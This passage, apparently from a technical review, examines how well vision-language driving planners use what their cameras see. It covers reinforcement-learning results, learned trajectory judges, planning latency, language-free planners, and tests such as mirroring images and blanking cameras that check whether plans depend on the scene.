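| | Close encounters, at fault | 12% | 11% |
| | Close encounters, all | 38% | 41% |
| | Progress | 54% | 48% |
| | Score, at-fault incidents only | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| | Score, all incidents | 0.16 | 0.16 |

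After reinforcement learning, the car left the road half as often, which is the most important gain. It also made about a ninth less progress, but that drop is too small to explain the whole improvement. Close encounters barely changed. The error on Physical AI AV, NVIDIA's driving dataset, rose slightly, so judging by that error alone would suggest that reinforcement learning had made the planner slightly worse.

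Most of the gain on the training scenes did not carry over to held-out scenes. The rater score rose by 0.50 on the Waymo scenes that supplied the rewards, to 8.45, which is above the human drivers' 8.13, but it rose by only 0.13 on held-out scenes.

The training was also less interactive than "reinforcement learning" may suggest, because NAVSIM scores only single plans. The head never had to recover from its own earlier mistakes. NVIDIA has released AlpaGym, a program that trains a planner on the results of complete closed-loop drives and currently supports Alpamayo 1.5.

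The Qwen Team also ran NVIDIA's models in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1 had an at-fault score of 0.58 and Alpamayo 1.5 had 0.45, both better than Qwen-Drive-1.0's 0.37. Alpamayo 1.5 had a lower open-loop error than Alpamayo 1, at 1.06 metres compared with 1.22, but drove worse in simulation. Standing still can also raise an AlpaSim score. Another planner, DriveWAM, scored 0.53 partly because it often stood still. It covered only 35% of its routes and had close encounters in 56% of the scenarios, many of them with traffic coming up behind.

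### Learned judges of trajectories

Calculating a safety reward requires labelled objects and a map, which most driving video lacks. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a one-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge trajectories from the front-camera image. The model writes a short assessment, then scores the trajectory on safety, progress, following the route command and obeying traffic law. On the paper's test set, its accuracy was 81% for collisions and 81% for leaving the drivable area, compared with 64% on each for the best untuned model tested.

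They used the judge to train a planner based on InternVL3-8B, another vision-language model, and tested the planner on Bench2Drive:

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned judge | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Calculated from rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules, plus the judge's scores for commands and traffic law | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

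The judge is a usable substitute when the rules can't be calculated. It helps only slightly when the rules are available. However, every version of the reward made the ride much less comfortable.

The judge was less useful for choosing among finished plans. When it chose among four trajectories from another planner, the NAVSIM score rose from 90.3 to 90.5, while perfect choices would have given 93.0. A judge that is wrong about one collision in five can probably still guide training over thousands of scenes, but it isn't accurate enough to pick the best of four similar plans.

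*DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller judge, with 34 million parameters, that also corrects the plan. It estimates whether a trajectory $\tau_{\text{init}}$ needs changing and, if so, predicts a direction $\hat{u}$ in which to shift the waypoints. The car then follows $\tau_{\text{init}} + \alpha\hat{u}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. He, Luo and colleagues report that this improves several planners on NAVSIM.

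### Planning fast enough

A trajectory head allows frequent planning because the language model doesn't have to run for each plan. AutoMoT stores the language model's keys and values and reuses them for several plans. Each plan then takes 37 milliseconds on a high-end desktop graphics card, or 63 with diffusion refinement. On the same card, SimLingo takes 430 milliseconds and OpenEMMA, which writes its answer as text, takes 7,683.

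The 37 milliseconds exclude refreshing the stored features, which takes another 80. Refreshing them for every plan brings the total to 117 milliseconds per plan, or 143 with refinement. Without refinement, a system that made ten plans a second and refreshed the features once a second would need about 450 milliseconds of computing per second, compared with about 1,170 if it refreshed them for every plan.

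The drawback is that the head works with an old view of the scene, although it also receives its own current camera and lidar data. In Huang and colleagues' test, using features that were a second old raised the L2 error only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. This is weak evidence that old features are harmless, because nuScenes errors barely depend on the scene.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, tested the idea in closed loop. They started with LMDrive, an open-source agent that follows written directions in the CARLA simulator, which advances in steps of 50 milliseconds. LMDrive's language model takes 89 milliseconds to run, so the original agent runs it on every second step and repeats the last command in between. They froze the seven-billion-parameter language model and added a 337-million-parameter head. The language model processes one new frame every four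 steps, while the head plans at every step from the stored features and the current image. They trained the head with features of varying age so that it would learn to handle old ones.

| Agent | New commands per simulated second | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LMDrive | 10 | 28.8 | 37.0% |
| New head, every second step | 10 | 34.0 | 82.1% |
| New head, every step | 20 | 32.9 | 94.0% |

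The trajectory head itself brought most of the improvement. Planning twice as often increased the distance covered and cut red-light violations by a third, but didn't raise the driving score. The fastest version hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the original agent.

On eight longer routes in a town the head had not been trained on, neither agent drove well enough to be usable. The original agent covered 12.7% of the distance on average and scored 5.98, largely by standing still. The new agent covered 85.4%, but collisions and red-light violations cut its score to 2.96. It had learned to follow a route but not to deal with traffic, which Li and colleagues attribute to training on short clips from a single town.

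The new system is also slightly slower than its paper's title implies. The model needs 32 milliseconds per step, but the complete agent takes 58, or about 17 commands a second in real time. The simulator pauses until the agent responds, whereas real traffic would keep moving.

### Driving well without language

If a head can do most of the driving, the language model may be unnecessary. The best nuPlan results support this view. *DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a planner that averages 93.57. It has 5.7 million parameters, about 1/700 as many as Qwen3-VL-4B, and uses no language. It receives the positions of up to 96 road users, a map, the traffic lights and two goal points on the route, and controls the car's steering and acceleration directly.

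DriveRL learned entirely by trial and error. It started from random weights and never copied a human driver; the recordings supplied only the starting scenes and the goals. Up to 196,608 simulated scenes ran in parallel on 96 graphics processors, with most surrounding vehicles reacting to the traffic ahead. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big).$$

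Here $h_t$ is a penalty for serious failures, $d_t$ is 1 if such a failure ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, rule compliance, and comfort. Because the scores are multiplied, a smooth ride can't make up for a low safety score. A drive lasts up to 110 steps, so a perfect one earns 1 from this term.

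This kind of training addresses compounding errors directly. When DriveRL drifts out of its lane, it has to continue from there, and it receives more reward if it gets back. Before finalising an action, it briefly simulates a few alternatives and switches only if one looks clearly better. This search adds little, since the average is 93.01 without it.

DriveRL's 93.57 is its average score across Val14, Test14-hard and Test14-random, each run in reactive and non-reactive traffic. Its average on Test14-hard must therefore be at least 80.7, even if it scored 100 on the other two sets. PlanAgent, which uses GPT-4V, scored 72.5 and 76.8 on Test14-hard. *TerraZero* (2026) also trained a planner without demonstrations, by having it drive among copies of itself. That planner scored above 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic, compared with 91.79 for PDM-Closed.

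DriveRL succeeds partly because it closely fits the benchmark. It trains on nuPlan scenes, with traffic that follows roughly the same car-following formula as nuPlan's reactive vehicles, and it gets nearly perfect information about its surroundings. The camera-only planner that gives *DriveZero* its name is therefore the fairer comparison for a vision-language model. It learned by copying DriveRL's trajectories and scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, ahead of Qwen-Drive-1.0's 90.7 and the human drivers' 94.8. It was also fitted to its benchmark to some extent, because the component that chooses among its proposed trajectories learned from NAVSIM-style scores.

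KE:SAI's policy supports the same conclusion with far fewer resources. It has 68 million parameters, about a 140th as many as Alpamayo 1, and plans from two front-camera images, the car's speed and up to three points on the route. Training took less than a day and used about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours of NVIDIA's own data for Alpamayo 1. KE:SAI reports that its policy beats both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim.

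The training recipe focuses on preventing the policy from taking shortcuts. A planner that receives the car's speed can reduce its training error by keeping that speed, but it then brakes too late when the car in front slows down. Ego-MLP's low error on nuScenes shows how much this shortcut can lower the error. A planner that always receives route points can steer towards them without using the images. KE:SAI therefore trains the network to interpret images first, adds the speed in a second stage, and adds the route points only in a third. Even then, it removes each of the three points 91% of the time, which leaves about 75% of the examples with none.

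KE:SAI is not a neutral party, because it co-hosts NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a contest that uses the simulator, and its training data includes about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. In October 2026 the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly failed some drives, so AlpaSim scores from different versions may not be comparable. The comparison also leaves out Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA's newer model. But KE:SAI has published its code, data recipe and weights, so others can check the result.

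### Rare scenes and instructions

These benchmarks may contain too few of the situations in which a language model's general knowledge would help. NVIDIA's *alpamayo 1 5 10b* page gives some evidence for this. On challenging cases, the model's planning error was 0.868, compared with 0.994 for a version that outputs only trajectories, an improvement of about 12%. This error measures only the closest of several candidate trajectories, so it doesn't show that the car would pick the right one. The result is also open-loop and comes from the model's developer.

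Results on Waymo's rare situations are less favourable. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive-1.0 scored 7.78 on the held-out scenes, the same as UniPlan, a planner without a language model. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive-1.0 to 7.91, but UniPlan might have gained from it as well. If general knowledge from text helped much in rare situations, Qwen-Drive-1.0 should have outscored UniPlan before reinforcement learning.

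DriveRL's results don't settle the question either. Its inputs represent two crashed cars as two stationary vehicles, so it can't recognise an accident. It may still have learned to drive around stationary vehicles, which is often all an accident requires. Its 93.57 average doesn't include interPlan, whose accident scenes would test this.

A stronger argument for using a language model is that it can take instructions. DriveRL and KE:SAI's policy can follow a route given as points, but they can't process a request such as "overtake the car in front" or "stop behind the white van". LMDrive can at least accept such sentences. Most benchmarks don't score this ability, and some don't even test whether the car follows basic commands. Chen and colleagues describe a NAVSIM-style case in which the car should turn right into a side road but continues straight ahead, and still gets a high score because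 it hits nothing and stays on the road.

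## Testing whether the output depends on the scene

A planner's output is grounded if it depends on the scene in the way the scene's geometry requires. A good driving score doesn't establish this, because many tests reward behaviour that needs no information about other road users. Ego-MLP, for example, predicts human paths on nuScenes without that information. In closed-loop tests, driving slowly can be enough to score well.

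De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, show how far this can go. They ran fixed policies in highway-env, a simple simulator that draws traffic from above, with 32 episodes for each policy:

| Policy | Average distance | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow down | 514 m | 3.1% |
| Scripted controller that knows every vehicle's true position | 445 m | 37.5% |
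| Random actions | 339 m | 78.1% |
| Always steer left | 211 m | 87.5% |
| Always go straight | 146 m | 100% |

The policy of always slowing down led to one crash, compared with 12 for the scripted controller. It also covered the most distance, presumably because crashes cut the other policies' episodes short. The scripted controller is a weak baseline, since by default it drives straight ahead at high speed, but a language model that answered "slow" to every picture would still look like a careful driver in this simulator.

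### What each test isolates

De Curtò and colleagues test whether a model uses the image by changing it while keeping the prompt fixed. The model chooses one of five actions: LEFT, RIGHT, STRAIGHT, SLOW or STOP.

| Input | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same picture again | How often the answer changes for no reason |
| A plain grey picture | Whether the model uses the image at all |
| Random coloured pixels | Whether it uses any recognisable content |
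| Another frame from the same scenario | Whether it uses the details of this moment |
| A frame from a different scenario | Whether it uses the general traffic situation |
| No picture | Whether the prompt alone produces the same answer |
| A mirror image | Whether it can tell left from right |

The repeated picture matters because hosted models can give different answers to identical queries, even with the temperature set to zero. If $a$ is the share of frames on which the model chooses the same action for the real and the grey picture, and $s$ is the share on which it contradicts itself when it gets the real picture twice, then the adjusted dependence on the image is

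$$D = (1 - a) - s.$$

Kimi-K3, a large hosted model, changed its answer on 77% of frames when the picture was grey and on 79% when the picture stayed the same, so $D$ is −0.02. The 77% alone would suggest strong dependence on the picture, and a standard significance test also indicated dependence. Without the repeated queries, de Curtò and colleagues would have classified a practically random controller as grounded.

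Unreadable answers can mislead in a similar way. One model gave no usable answer for 54 of 144 grey pictures but for only one real picture. Counting these as changed actions makes the model seem to depend on the image, but its readable answers did not differ between grey and real pictures.

The mirror test is the only one that checks left-right geometry. The simulator draws the road horizontally, so de Curtò and colleagues flip the picture top to bottom. This moves an obstacle on the car's left to its right, so LEFT should become RIGHT and vice versa, while the other three actions should stay the same. The test is uninformative for a model that never chooses LEFT or RIGHT.

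### How untuned models did

MiniCPM-V-4.5, one of five hosted models, got a perfect score on the grey-picture test because it never contradicted itself and changed its answer on every frame when the picture was grey. But it chose SLOW on 142 of the 144 real frames, so it could do little more than tell a road from a grey picture.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B responded to the picture more sensibly. The typical gap to the vehicle ahead was 5 metres when it chose STOP, 27 when it chose SLOW and 33 when it chose LEFT. It also chose STOP every time the picture was grey, random or missing. However, it failed the mirror test on all 50 frames where it had chosen LEFT. It chose SLOW for 25 of the mirrored pictures, LEFT for 24 and STOP for one. It never chose RIGHT in any condition. LEFT seems to have been its output for a clear road.

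De Curtò and colleagues then made the task easier for six smaller models that they ran themselves. They enlarged the picture and added a legend and a 10-metre ruler. To pass, a model had to recognise close vehicles and give consistent answers for 288 pairs of original and mirrored pictures. In the table, an ordinary image-reading program measured the gap ahead with an average error of 9 centimetres.

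| Model | Recognising close vehicles (balanced accuracy) | Correct left-right swaps | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading program | 1.000 | 1.000 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.867 | 0.097 of 93 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 0.858 | 0.000 of 43 | 8 of 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.641 | 0.020 of 199 | 1 of 12 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 0.534 | 0.134 of 112 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.502 | 0.000 of 1 | 12 of 12 |
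| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.445 | 0.119 of 134 | 1 of 12 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on frames with a close vehicle and the accuracy on frames without one, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

None of the six models passed. The best swap rate, 0.134, is lower than the 0.2 that a model would get by answering each mirrored picture at random. The program's perfect results show that the pictures contained the necessary information.

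Four of the six models nevertheless crashed in only one of 12 episodes each, fewer than the program with near-perfect perception. One of them, Qwen3.5, chose SLOW in 308 of its 310 decisions. The number of crashes is a poor measure of how well a model could recognise a close vehicle. Qwen3.5 was the best of the six at this and Qwen3-VL the worst, yet each crashed in only one episode. Gemma 4 was almost as good as Qwen3.5 but crashed in eight.

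The results also depend on the prompt. Adding worked examples made Qwen2.5-VL-72B choose its most common action 96% of the time, up from 37%. Adding a warning that earlier controllers had failed by repeating one action instead raised the share to 93%. A model that fails with one prompt may therefore still be able to use the picture. More varied answers don't prove that it can, since random answers also vary.

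### Adding a good controller

A conventional planner might be able to make up for poor decisions. De Curtò and colleagues tested this with a simulated rover that had a forward-facing camera. Once a second, Gemma 4 chose one of five high-level actions. A path optimiser then worked out the steering and speed five times a second. The optimiser stayed the same throughout, and only the source of the decisions changed:

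| Source of decisions | Goals reached, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Always LEFT | 24 |
| None (optimiser alone) | 23 |
| Random | 14 |
| Gemma 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 4, mirrored pictures | 8 |
| Gemma 4, blank pictures | 0 |

The optimiser did far better without Gemma 4, and random decisions harmed its performance less than Gemma 4's did. Gemma 4 chose STOP 82% of the time, so the rover often didn't reach its goal. Gemma 4's decisions depended on the picture, since a blank one made the rover stop permanently, but mirroring the picture didn't change the number of goals reached.

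The rover never crashed in these runs, because the optimiser received the obstacles' true positions from the simulator. In a harder set of 32 runs, the optimiser did not receive these positions. When Gemma 4 controlled only the sideways movement, the rover crashed every time. When the model also controlled the speed, the rover crashed 11 times and never reached the goal, mainly because it kept stopping. With the optimiser alone in control and given the true positions, the rover reached 30 of the 32 goals.

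De Curtò and colleagues call this experiment exploratory, partly because they have no record of the exact model version. It used one small model, and language models have helped some of the hybrid planners tested on nuPlan. But it confirms that a controller can't supply geometry that is missing from both its instructions and its own inputs.

### A vote on hazards

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 were fairly good at recognising a close vehicle, and mirroring the picture shouldn't change that judgement. De Curtò and colleagues therefore had both models judge the original and mirrored pictures, and counted a hazard if at least two of the four answers were positive. They chose the models and the threshold using 16 frames, then tested this voting method on 272 others.

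The vote reached a balanced accuracy of 0.954, compared with about 0.87 for Gemma 4 when given only the original picture. Balanced accuracy is the right measure here because the published figures imply that 212 of the 272 frames contained a hazard, so always answering "hazard" would have been right 78% of the time. When the votes tie, another system could take over. On the 82% of frames without a tie, the vote's balanced accuracy was 0.973.

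So a model that can't choose the correct side may still help detect that something is close. But the ordinary program did even better on the same drawings, so the vote would be useful only if it also worked on real camera images, where simple programs fail. De Curtò and colleagues haven't tested that.

The whole study has similar limits. It used simple simulators and mostly small models, and it did not test any GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The models also chose among a few actions instead of writing trajectories. A model that confuses LEFT and RIGHT might still place waypoints correctly, although that would be surprising.

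### Fine-tuned planners without images

Fine-tuning could teach a model to use the scene or simply to extrapolate the car's motion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these possibilities by training versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different inputs. They used about 50,000 examples from nuPlan and tested each version in traffic that did not react to the car.

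| Version | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Untuned, all inputs | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuned, all inputs, with written reasoning | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuned, all inputs, no reasoning | 92.6 |
| Fine-tuned, **no images**, no reasoning | 92.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoning, no past path | 87.9 |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoning, no past path or current motion | 81.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoning, images only | 79.2 |

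The planner without images did as well as the others, although it had no information about traffic, lanes or lights. Song and colleagues also gave the finished reasoning model images of a contradictory scene, and its score fell by only 0.1 points.

These scores appear to cover only three seconds of driving, while a full nuPlan scene lasts up to 15 seconds. Over three seconds, continuing the current motion is often good enough. So although the result is strong evidence that the planner didn't use its images much, it doesn't show that a planner without images could complete a normal drive.

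The first two rows are a rare closed-loop comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning. It gained 55 points, but a model without images gained just as much, so most of the gain could come from learning the output format and how cars normally move.

Some drop in score is expected without motion data, because any planner needs to know the car's speed and a still image doesn't show it. The images-only version still scored 42 points more than the untuned model, so fine-tuning may well have taught it to get some information from the images when it had no easier source.

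Song and colleagues then added a false sideways velocity to the motion data, equal to 10% of the car's speed. The images contradicted it, but the end of the fine-tuned planner's path still moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as if the planner had followed the false velocity exactly. Untuned GPT-4o was also misled, but its path moved by only 2.6 metres. When the researchers mirrored the car's past path, the fine-tuned planner turned the wrong way in every example tested, even though its written reasoning still gave the correct direction.

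Reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem. An untuned model trained this way scored 84.5 with all inputs and 55.4 with images only. However, the training rewarded matching the human driver's position and speed, which a planner can do by extrapolating. Song and colleagues didn't test rewards for avoiding collisions, which might have a different effect.

Fine-tuning doesn't always lead to dependence on motion data, and some other fine-tuned planners depend on it less. *PixelPilot* (2026) describes a planner whose L2 error was 0.71 with images alone and 0.90 with motion data alone. In the same comparison, OmniDrive and Impromptu VLA had lower error with motion data alone than with images alone. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that retraining a planner without the car's motion data lowered its NAVSIM score (PDMS) only from 86.8 to 86.2.

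Some of these experiments retrain a planner without one of its inputs. This shows whether a planner needs that input, since the new version can learn to use something else. A developer who wants to know whether a particular finished planner uses an input needs the other kind of experiment, which changes the input without retraining the planner.

### DriveBench and damaged images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests how well 12 models answer questions about driving when the images are poor. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including fog, darkness, motion blur and camera failure, and also tests the models with black images. GPT-3.5 grades the answers.

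Removing the images lowered some models' scores on the planning questions only slightly. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.8 to 73.2, and that of DriveLM, a model fine-tuned for driving, fell from 68.7 to 65.2. Other models lost much more; InternVL2 fell from 53.3 to 34.6. A model without images can still score well by giving general advice, such as keeping a safe distance. Some other questions also provided clues in their wording, by naming the camera and the object's position in the image.

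Fine-tuned models do use images for some questions. Without them, DriveLM's score for predicting other road users' movements fell from 44.3 to 4.7. But DriveBench grades answers, not trajectories, so its results mainly show the risk of judging a planner by its answers. USB, a successor described in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), covers 20 kinds of disturbance but likewise grades decisions and reasoning.

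A small drop in performance on damaged images is also ambiguous, because fog would not affect a planner that doesn't use its camera images. Robustness is evidence of good planning only if another test shows that the planner's output changes when something important in the scene changes.

### Detecting an obstacle without stopping for it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested whether Alpamayo 1.5's plans depend on the scene. They created pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Any difference between the plans for a pair must come from the obstacle or from the planner's randomness.

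The car drove into the obstacle in 58% of the planned trajectories. Using the model's internal representation of the images, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of scene apart with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The representation therefore contained information about the obstacle, but that information had too little influence on the plan.

On real recordings, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The images mattered relatively more for steering. A single overall score for image use could therefore hide the fact that a planner uses the images to steer but sets its speed mostly from recent motion.

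The problem persisted when the car could replan. Cercola and colleagues took reconstructed real drives and made the vehicle ahead stop. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle 13 times. It had no such collisions when the vehicle ahead drove on as recorded.

They also showed that the model could produce a safe plan. Its trajectory head uses flow matching, so they added a correction at each step that pushed the path away from the obstacle's known position. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell from 13 to zero without any retraining. In CARLA, the share of plans that entered the obstacle fell from 58% to 15%, and the remaining failures were all at 8 metres, where a car or truck left too little room to stop.

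This fix relies on knowing exactly where the obstacle is. Estimating its position from the model's own representation worked nearly as well at new CARLA sites, but the estimates didn't transfer to the reconstructed drives. Even after retraining on those images, the detector was better at distinguishing a vehicle from an empty road than at distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a moving one. In its current form, it would probably make the car brake for ordinary traffic.

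All the obstacles were artificial, and Alpamayo 1.5 may handle real ones better. But the pairs include cases where the car heads straight for a stationary obstacle at speed, which almost never happens in recordings of human driving.

Training directly on obstacle geometry may work better than copying recorded paths. In *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive*, Berger, Winter and Flohr (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with a trajectory head to plan paths for a small robot. The model received a goal and a depth image, and training penalised paths that passed close to obstacles. In unseen simulated environments, the model scored 0.92 to 0.96 on a measure that rewards reaching the goal by a short path, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for a specialised planner.

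A version that used colour images instead of depth failed completely in one forest scenario. It often mistook shadows for obstacles, so its output depended on the scene but did not always match the actual layout of obstacles.

### Whether the trajectory follows the stated reasoning

Many driving VLAs write a short explanation before their trajectory. If the trajectory depends on the explanation, changing the explanation should change the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four fine-tuned models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the decision in each model's own explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model continue from there.

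Any change of wording can move the path slightly, so they also paraphrased each explanation and subtracted the shift this caused. They then compared the remaining shift with the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved the path by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average.

| Model | Effect of changing the decision, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
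| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14% to 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version | 2% to 15% | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA, on nuScenes | 1% to 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, on NVIDIA's data | 1% to 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | −1% to 4% | Too few scenes |

The ranges cover three ways of changing the decision. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the explanation or replacing it with meaningless filler usually had a larger effect than changing its content.

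AutoVLA's path usually matches its stated direction, but reversing the stated direction barely changes the path. The most likely reason is that both depend on something else, such as the route instruction in the prompt. A match between the two therefore does not by itself show that the stated direction influences the path.

The two Alpamayo models have the opposite problem. Changing the explanation has some effect, but the stated direction matches the path only about half the time, no better than chance. The comparison may be a little unfair to them, because their explanations often describe a small nudge around something, and on a bend the road can take the car in the other direction. Measuring the path's offset from the lane centre would avoid this.

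The small effects in the table could also be a result of good planning. The altered decision usually contradicts the images, and a good planner shouldn't swerve left around a truck because a sentence wrongly places it on the right. Song and colleagues' test is ambiguous in the same way. They inserted a decision from another scene, and the score fell by only 0.2 points. The planner may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have correctly rejected a bad instruction, but the second explanation is hard to believe because this planner's output is insensitive to its images.

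Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object mentioned in each explanation. The new explanations never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging. The new trajectories didn't always match the new explanations, but the paper gives only examples of this, without reporting how often it happened.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that when disturbed sensor data changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation, the model's trajectory moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. A sudden change in the explanation could therefore serve as a warning that the plan is unreliable, even if the explanation doesn't control the car.

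Correct answers about a scene are poor evidence of how a model will drive in it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about which objects affect the car and what would happen if the scene were different. Across the models, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with trajectory error (−0.1). Driving models also scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on the questions than the general models they resemble most. The gap was largest for Alpamayo 1.5, perhaps partly because badly formatted answers counted as wrong.

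### Experiments still to run

None of these studies tests whether a planner like GPT-Driver uses the objects in its text prompt. The experiment would be easy, because a program can edit text exactly, without the visual flaws that come with altering a photograph. It could reverse the sign of every sideways coordinate and swap LEFT with RIGHT. If $f(s)$ is the planned trajectory for scene $s$, $M$ is the mirror operation and $f'(s)$ is a second run on the same scene, the mirror error is

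$$E = \overline{\lVert f(Ms) - M f(s) \rVert} - \overline{\lVert f'(s) - f(s) \rVert},$$

where the bars are averages over scenes and waypoints. A grounded planner should score close to zero. So should one that always drives straight ahead, so the experiment also needs scenes with an obstacle in the path. Moving a stationary pedestrian from 40 metres ahead to 10, in small steps, should make the planned speed fall. Moving the same pedestrian onto the pavement should let it rise again. Mirroring also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which could confuse a planner trained in one country, but nuScenes includes both.

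It is also unclear whether fine-tuning makes the same model's output depend more or less on the scene. Song and colleagues compared scores before and after fine-tuning, but they didn't change the scene for the untuned version. Running the mirror and pedestrian tests on both versions would answer the question. Testing a third version, fine-tuned on the car's motion alone, would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the format and typical speeds.

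Testing whether stated reasoning affects the trajectory requires scenes with two good options, such as a van that the car can pass on either side. If changing "pass on the left" to "pass on the right" in the reasoning moves the path to the other side, the trajectory follows the reasoning. If the path doesn't move, danger can't be the explanation, because both options are safe.

No one has run such tests on the strongest general models as drivers. GPT-6 Astra finished the DrivingBench cone course on its second attempt. Testing it on a mirror image of the course would show whether it was steering by the cones or relying partly on information from the first attempt.

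The most useful experiment for a developer would be to check whether these tests predict crashes. This would mean measuring the mirror error and the response to obstacles for at least a dozen planners, then running them all on interPlan or another closed-loop benchmark with unusual scenes. If the grounded planners crash less than others with the same L2 error, developers could use the tests to reject bad models before running simulations, which take more compute.
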